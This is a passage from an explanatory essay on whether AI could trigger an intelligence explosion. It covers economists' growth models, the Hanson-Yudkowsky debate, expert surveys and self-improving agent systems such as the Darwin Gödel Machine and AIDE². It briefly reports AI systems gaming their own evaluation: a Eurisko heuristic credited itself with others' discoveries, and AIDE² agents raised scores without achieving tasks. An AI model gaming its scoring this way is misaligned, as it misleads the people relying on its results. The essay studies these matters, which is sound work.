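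Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

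That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points comes to 4% per point. An average over the whole period could also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. In a July 2026 note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

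This approach avoids the problem in Hutter's chess example, where the choice of scale determined whether intelligence exploded. A different scale for capability would change the second and third factors but not their product, because capability is only an intermediate step between efficient software and research effort.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord points out that the core model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because A measures efficiency. A laboratory could have billions of AI researchers, none of them more able than the first. That alone would not be a singularity in Chalmers's sense. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that were a better use of their time.

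This is reasonable if AI can already do every part of the research, but otherwise extra copies may not help much. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks only people can do, and assumes that progress on one kind is a poor substitute for progress on the other. An explosion then requires both that efficiency rise fast enough to supply more AI labour and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the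 same computing power over all of them, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

Each requirement has its own ratio, with a threshold of 1. The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli got a ratio of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

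The 60% figure is probably the weakest part of this calculation. It assumes that every doubling in task length makes the same share of the remaining work automatable, and that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. METR's tests use software and research tasks that people have completed and timed. Deciding what to investigate, which Salvaggio considers a weakness of current systems, may not fit this pattern.

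Tadepalli ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the runs, which is more informative. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates led to an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would therefore tell us more about whether an explosion would happen than knowing all the other inputs together.

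### Experiments may need more chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If every idea needs a large experiment and the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add them to the growth equation by treating research effort as a mixture of labour and computing power.

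In their model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips limits research effort no matter how much labour is added. With σ at 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, for example, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the effort of a laboratory that began with one unit of each input. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

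Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies' use of it per employee rose so much that the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the leading models were also growing, so an experiment at nearly their scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

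The two estimates have opposite implications, and 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second method counts experiments by dividing research computing power by training computing power, so under this assumption the number of experiments never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited in a later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

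One reply to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But the same algorithms make the leading model more powerful for its size, and if researchers always have to test ideas at nearly the scale of that model, they can't run any more tests than before. Another reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. If AI became steadily better than people at predicting how a small test would turn out at full scale, a laboratory could keep getting more from the same chips. Historical spending by human-run laboratories offers little evidence on whether it could do so for long.

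### The time it takes to retrain

The growth equation also assumes that every gain in efficiency immediately adds to the research effort. But a laboratory may have to spend months training a new model from scratch before it can use a discovery. Eth and Davidson found possible workarounds for both this delay and the cost of experiments.

A fixed training time would rule out a mathematical singularity because, as Ord shows, growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be very fast. If a laboratory produced a new model every four months, and each was ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would grow exponentially, rising a thousandfold every year.

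Training times could also fall. A laboratory whose algorithms become four times as efficient can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time, use the gain to train a more capable model in the same time as before, or do some of both. Some improvements, such as faster code for running an existing model, need no retraining. So retraining would probably slow the loop more at some stages than at others, but a shortage of experiments would be a stronger reason to expect the loop to fail.

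### Letting the economy grow as well

All these calculations hold computing power fixed, because building chip factories and data centres is slow. Over several years, however, AI could help pay for more chips and improve their design. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

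A software loop that is too weak to cause an explosion on its own could therefore still contribute to one. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fall short of the threshold of 1, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1. A milder form of this already happens inside AI companies, whose growing revenue helps them buy more chips.

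Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automated software research and automated 5% of research in other sectors, the model reached a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this outcome as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's requirement for capability. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast from the present.

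### How long the returns can last

Writing the hypothesis as a growth model has given the two sides a specific number to disagree about. In the core model, a software-driven explosion occurs if and only if λ/β is above 1, so a sceptic who accepts the model has to believe that it isn't. Chalmers's δ could not serve this purpose because nobody can measure it yet.

But the number has to stay above 1, and the model assumes it does by treating λ and β as constants. If β rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first few rounds, the returns exponent would drop from 1.1 to 0.9, and the acceleration would end. Ord also questions the power law, because other equations produce growth that overtakes every exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote.

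Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop could be strong at first and then weaken. If AI is good at improving only some of the processes in training a model, the rest become bottlenecks like those Thorstad described. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double that use. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress may come in "growth spurts" that fade unless AI also learns to improve the slower parts.

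Historical estimates of the returns can't show when such a change will come, because they cover a period when people did most of the research and had more computing power every year. AI systems doing the research might use up the easy improvements sooner than people would have, or find kinds of improvement that people had missed. Either would change β from its historical value.

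## How to reason about an event that has never happened

Anyone who applies the economists' historical estimates to research by machines assumes that a trend will continue even when what produces it changes. In the 2008 blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when that assumption is safe. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have almost unprecedented effects. They disagreed about which kinds of reasoning could support more specific predictions.

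### Old trends and new causes

Hanson started from the statistics of past events. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he listed four occasions when growth had switched to a much faster rate: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He called these "singularities", using the word more loosely than Chalmers did. If the pattern continued, another switch would be substantially overdue within a century, and the new doubling time would be between a week and a month.

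This forecast is dramatic, since an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. But Hanson argued that each switch had given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last, partly because people had become better at sharing information. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the whole economy to speed up. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

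Hanson uses what psychologists call the outside view. People who plan a project by imagining each step usually underestimate how long it will take, and their estimates are better when they ask how long similar projects took. He warned readers to "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception".

Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's. He denied that it works when the causes change. Moore's law was produced by human engineers, whose brains all ran at about the same speed. If they thought a million times faster, then in about 21 hours they would have as much time to think as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, so it would be strange to expect their next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half.

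Yudkowsky later compared this argument to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasting a new policy's effects has to start from the causes of people's behaviour. Yudkowsky wanted to forecast AI progress in the same way, although he admitted that his causal reasoning supported only loose conclusions. He could say that progress should speed up, but not by how much.

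Yudkowsky also questioned Hanson's list. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he asked Hanson to give the causal reasoning for putting farming and self-improving AI in one category, and "not just say, 'Well, I expect this Singularity to resemble past Singularities.'"

Hanson replied that people always understand new things through concepts they formed from old ones, and that they should choose concepts that suit their purpose. A hammer's volume and weight help in estimating the cost of transporting it, but its colour and texture are more useful for deciding how it would look on a wall. Thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly developed his own. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," Hanson wrote in a post that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

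Hanson also offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart's work as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak feedback, because the team members could improve their software but not their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to redesign the algorithms it thinks with.

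Two years after the debate, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks a different set of past cases. Hanson compared the singularity to farming and industry. A commenter compared it to religious and political beliefs in a coming new world, which by his count had never come true. Ray Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts. The outside view has no rule for choosing a comparison, and neither does Thorstad's burden of proof.

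People disagree about causal models too, as Yudkowsky conceded. He thought those disagreements were easier to settle because one can check each part of a model. That is true only if somebody can measure the parts, and in 2008 nobody could measure "optimisation power". Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law shows that a trend produced by human engineers is a poor guide to what much faster engineers would do. But Hanson was right that an untested concept can't show how large the difference would be. The growth model that economists now use borrows from both men by taking a tested equation and replacing human researchers with AI researchers.

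### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Hanson had asked for an analysis as detailed as those in the economics of growth. Yudkowsky responded in 2013 with a long technical report on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its hardware or algorithms, and how quickly it can invest that gain in the next improvement.

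He illustrated the question with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in 1942. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round produces.

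Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if w units of work yield a gain of log(w), a million units yield about 14, and adding those 14 to the million barely changes the next result. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the world economy, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new factories.

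Yudkowsky thought the third possibility was the most likely. He also complained that Hanson's model of an economy of emulated brains allowed for more workers but not for faster, larger or better-designed minds, so its growth estimates were bound to be too low. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that he had not meant to suggest these effects were negligible.

### What evolution, chess and computer chips can show

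Yudkowsky relied most on evidence from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

He drew a second argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When more efficient ways of thinking evolved, a smaller brain could have kept the same abilities and left more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The benefits of extra thinking for survival and reproduction must therefore have kept outweighing the energy it used. A fourfold increase also counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially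 more hardware.

Yudkowsky considered several objections, including that natural selection may have begun to favour intelligence more strongly, so that equal periods of time did not involve equal selection pressure. He replied that the benefit of each mutation cannot have shrunk very far, or evolution would have nearly stopped. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to do so. Mutations with smaller benefits spread more slowly and disappear more often.

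Another objection is that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they have language and can build up knowledge over generations. That gain might happen only once. Yudkowsky accepted that such one-time gains exist, but doubted that a species as young as ours had already made all of them.

These replies are reasonable, and the fossil record is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but it can't support much more. Nobody has a scale for comparing the gain from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the gain that followed, and selection rewards reproduction, which may not rise in step with intelligence. The record also contains no example of the feedback that an explosion requires, because no early human used a better brain to design the next one. Yudkowsky had to add that feedback by asking what would happen if the power doing the improving grew along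 with the mind being improved. The answer depends on how fast the difficulty rises, and we can't measure that from fossils.

Ratings from computer chess give mixed evidence. Exponentially faster hardware raises a program's rating only linearly, as Thorstad also noted, because the program searches just a few moves further ahead. But better software raised ratings too. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. Yudkowsky compared it with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A 500-point lead gives the higher-rated program odds of about 18 to 1.

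Chess is therefore good evidence that better algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware, which matters for any explosion that happens too fast for anyone to build new chips. It is weaker evidence about reinvestment, because people made all the improvements, and a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. When economists later compared those improvements with the effort behind them, their central estimate of the return was 0.83, below the threshold of 1.

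Yudkowsky's third main example, Moore's law, gives the simplest picture of an explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months when researchers think at a constant speed, and that the researchers then become programs running on the computers they design. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. If y is the logarithm of computing speed, the equation is

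dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(c − t)

where c is the time at which y becomes infinite.

This calculation ignores the growing research effort behind Moore's law, though Yudkowsky noted that Intel's chips had improved faster than its spending on them had grown. Researchers who think faster would also still have to wait for factories and experiments. Yudkowsky called the calculation the "fully naive" version of the argument and did not think it would matter much in practice, because he expected better algorithms to outweigh faster hardware. Moore's law gives a reason to expect faster researchers to make faster progress, but it does not justify the 36-month figure.

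Yudkowsky knew that arguing informally from such examples could not settle the matter. He proposed that people on each side write down their assumptions as growth curves and say which curves they think are inconsistent with history. Somebody could then put all the curves into one model, give more weight to simple ones, and calculate what the remaining curves predict. He expected this to yield a few yes-or-no answers but no precise rates. He thought it would predict an explosion, because most regular curves that don't lead to one were already inconsistent with history. But he had not done the calculation, so that conclusion rests on his judgement of the evidence.

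Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a broader case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, they saw a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, and concluded from the feedback loops in several coming technologies that AI above the human level would almost certainly lead to one. Feedback loops alone make that near-certainty hard to justify, since a loop with k below 1 doesn't produce an explosion. In a published comment on the chapter, Hanson objected that their worries had little to do with AI in particular. He argued that faster change of any kind increases conflict between generations, and he saw intelligent machines as one more generation of descendants. His comment addresses whether the outcome would be uniquely dangerous, but not whether the explosion would happen.

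### The record of forecasts

Forecasters who reasoned from mechanisms have often been wrong about dates. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much computing power would match a human brain and predicted when supercomputers would have it. They reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec's hardware forecast followed a measured trend, but he overestimated what that much computing power would be enough to achieve.

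Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still about four years away. A forecast that covers 25 years is much more likely to be right than one that names a single date.

None of these results tests Good's central claim, which is about what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. A forecaster who is wrong about when a process will start may still be right about how it will run. But the failures are a reason to distrust any date that depends on knowing how much intelligence a given amount of hardware or effort will produce.

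We can judge Hanson and Yudkowsky by what they expected. In 2008, Hanson thought emulated brains would probably come before other forms of human-level AI, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first such AI by hand. The leading systems of 2026 fit neither description, since they got most of their knowledge by learning from huge collections of text. The two also disagreed about Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. Hanson admired it because he thought knowing a great deal might matter more than a clever design. Yudkowsky said a machine could not acquire real knowledge that way. Later progress partly supports both, since vast knowledge turned out to be essential but machines had to learn it for themselves.

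AI development so far looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies improving their systems step by step. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. He also imagined an AI learning to predict protein structures late in an intelligence explosion, but DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without one. These points count against his detailed scenario more than against his basic argument, because he expected rapid growth to begin once an AI could do most of the work of improving itself, and people still direct much of that work.

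*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check because it includes figures for the speed of research. In early 2026 an imaginary American company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. By January 2027 its older model can double the pace and its newest can triple it. The speedup reaches about fourfold in March, and by September the company is making a year's worth of progress every week. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said their median forecasts for human-level AI were somewhat later than the story's dates.

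METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace by late 2026, mostly because of AI. That is close to the scenario's figure for that time, although METR looked at benchmark scores and the scenario is about algorithms. The agreement does little to support the most important part of the scenario, the rise from a threefold to about a fiftyfold speed-up between January and September 2027. A one-off speed-up could explain a doubling, but it could not easily explain that rise.

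### What experts expect

If neither trends nor mechanisms settle the question, one can ask the people who build the systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks.

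Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then works more and more independently until it can do research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important idea in advance.

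The researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. The two groups may differ partly because of what each has seen and partly because of the consequences of voicing its views. Company researchers had watched progress up close, and one recalled that objections from earlier years had "just turned out to be false". They also work for firms that need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. The academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot.

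The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about 14% took part. They found some people by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through personal contacts, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. One author did the main coding of the transcripts alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth. Thorstad thinks exponential growth can be far too slow for a singularity, so a researcher could accept this definition and still agree with him.

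Expertise has been a poor guide to accuracy in this field before. The founders of AI research, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, were much too optimistic, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, judged the difficulties better. Today's experts have one advantage over those founders, because some of them can observe AI systems already doing part of the research.

Several such people signed a white paper in September 2026. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists its authors as including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI could soon automate its own development, and that in one scenario a year of advances might take weeks. They estimated that once AI matches expert researchers, a single developer could run a workforce equal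 to millions of the best human researchers. They asked for independent evaluations, mandatory reporting of incidents and ways to pause some of the work.

The workforce estimate covers only the supply of researchers. According to Olson, the white paper called an explosion far from certain and listed limited computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs and difficulties with automation as things that could prevent it. Economists and sceptics have raised the same obstacles, so they disagree with the white paper less about what might stop an explosion than about how much to prepare for one. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that profit when people believe AI is powerful. But they asked for rules that could slow those companies down, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the warning well.

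## What programs that improve themselves have shown

Most of the experts' disagreement is about systems nobody has built yet, but smaller programs that try to improve themselves have existed since about 1980. Researchers can feed such a program's improvements into its next round of work and see what happens.

A rising score is not enough to show that Good's mechanism is at work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, separates gains on tasks from gains in the ability to make improvements. It calls the part of a system that proposes, tests and selects changes the improver. It recommends comparing a new improver with an old one by starting both from the same system with the same budget and measuring what each achieves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser standard, which is whether a retained change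 alters how the system produces its next improvement. A change could meet that standard and still make the improver worse, so the stricter question is whether the improved system makes further improvements faster or better than its predecessor did.

### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It used many heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue and which results were interesting. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown later explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it reached. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore explored heuristics as a subject too, applying its heuristics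 to the heuristics themselves.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 championship, in which players designed fleets on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and had to weigh about fifty factors for each ship. Lenat won with a fleet he had designed using Eurisko. He attributed about 40% of the win to the program and the rest to himself, since he had regularly gone through its results and discarded the bad ones.

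Lenat found it much harder than he had expected to move from discovering concepts to discovering heuristics. AM wrote mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much longer programs, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense, so Lenat had to design a new notation in which small changes made sense again. Eurisko also did not rate its own ideas reliably. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* describes a heuristic that earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

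Eurisko found some useful heuristics, but nobody reported that these made the next ones easier to find. Lenat concluded that a program needs far more knowledge before it can learn much by discovery, and turned to Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer.

### Tests instead of proofs

Language models removed one of Eurisko's difficulties, because they are trained on a great deal of code and the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful. Language models can't do that, but a program can try the change and measure the result.

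In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It began with a short program, the improver, that asked a language model for better versions of another program and kept the one with the best score. They then ran the improver on its own code. Successive versions of the improver got better results on new problems with GPT-4, but worse results with the weaker GPT-3.5. The procedure was the same, so the difference came from the model. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changed.

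Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions and organises its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites the scaffold and leaves the model alone. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each cycle has four steps:

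1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents that have high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's model studies the record of its attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

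After 80 cycles over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly practical improvements that a human programmer might make. For instance, the agents learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

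Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls, each with one part of the system switched off. In one, the original agent made all the changes, however good the other agents became. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, so each agent could build only on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both. Its archive proved useful on SWE-bench, where two agents in the line leading to the best one scored lower than their parents.

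The first control comes close to the strict test because it differs from the full system only in which agents make the changes. The full system scored higher, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. This doesn't show that their advantage grew from one generation to the next, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

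### Whether better programmers are better improvers

The DGM chooses parents largely by their coding scores. This makes sense if agents that code better are also better at improving themselves, which seems plausible because editing an agent is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The group includes Schmidhuber, whose earlier design required proof of every change.

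They compared agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. For the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44. Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), instead judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tasks, but its descendants pass only 12 of 60. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its descendants pass 33 of 60. A has the better individual score, but HGM would usually choose B because B and its descendants together passed 51% of their tasks, compared with 28% for A's clade. A clade's pass rate correlated with later success at 0.63 to 0.78. HGM scored 56.67% on a set of SWE-bench tasks, higher than the DGM, and used less than half as much computing time.

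Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that a Gödel machine can search for proofs without using any resources, which removes the main obstacle to building one. Perfect knowledge of a clade's potential is also unavailable, so HGM estimates that potential from the descendants an agent has produced so far.

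HGM shows that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself, but it doesn't measure that ability directly. A clade may do well because its first agent was good at improving itself, or because all the descendants inherited a useful feature that the first agent happened to have.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. Its agents have one part that does tasks and another that proposes changes and can rewrite both parts. In the DGM, people wrote the procedure for proposing changes, and the agents could not edit it. To measure how well the part that proposes changes works, Zhang and colleagues freeze it, let it produce 50 new agents from a given starting agent, and record how much better the best one is than the starting agent.

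Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents improve at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then tested the hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original improver achieved a gain of 0.0, while the evolved improvers achieved 0.630. When the researchers transferred only the improver and kept the original task-solving part, the gain was still 0.620. When they transferred only the task-solving part and kept the original improver, it was 0.100. Agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the first two tasks achieved nothing on the third. The hyperagents had added general aids to improvement, such as a record of past scores and notes on what had worked.

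This is good evidence that a program can become a better improver, although the test probably exaggerates the difference. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that failed to fix the format would score zero however good its other changes were. The advantage also shrank in a longer experiment, in which both kinds of hyperagent could keep rewriting their improvers for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience improved faster, but they reached 0.640 compared with 0.610 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

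### Programs that work on AI research

None of these systems improves the language model it runs on. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does so indirectly. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. This made an important part of the training code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

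AlphaEvolve is therefore part of a feedback loop, since it helped to train later versions of the models it uses, but the gain is small. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the normal improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms at about threefold a year, and at that rate a saving of 1% takes just over three days. Nobody has published a comparison of AlphaEvolve before and after the change, so it is not known whether the faster training made it better at making improvements.

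The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simpler program, autoresearch, in 2026. An agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps each edit that improves the model's score on test data. The small model gets better, but the agent uses a different model to make the edits, and that model doesn't change.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites another. The inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. The outer agent edits the inner agent's code, and the system accepts an edit only if the results improve on data the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same budget for each task, so none can raise its score by using more resources.

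In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks, including an unfamiliar weather-forecasting task. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which the agent raised its score without achieving the task's purpose fell from 55% to 32%, which suggests that the gains did not come from cheating.

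Progress seems to have slowed in the second half of the run. On two of the four outside benchmarks, the version the system accepted at step 47 did better than the final version from step 85. Two other complete runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

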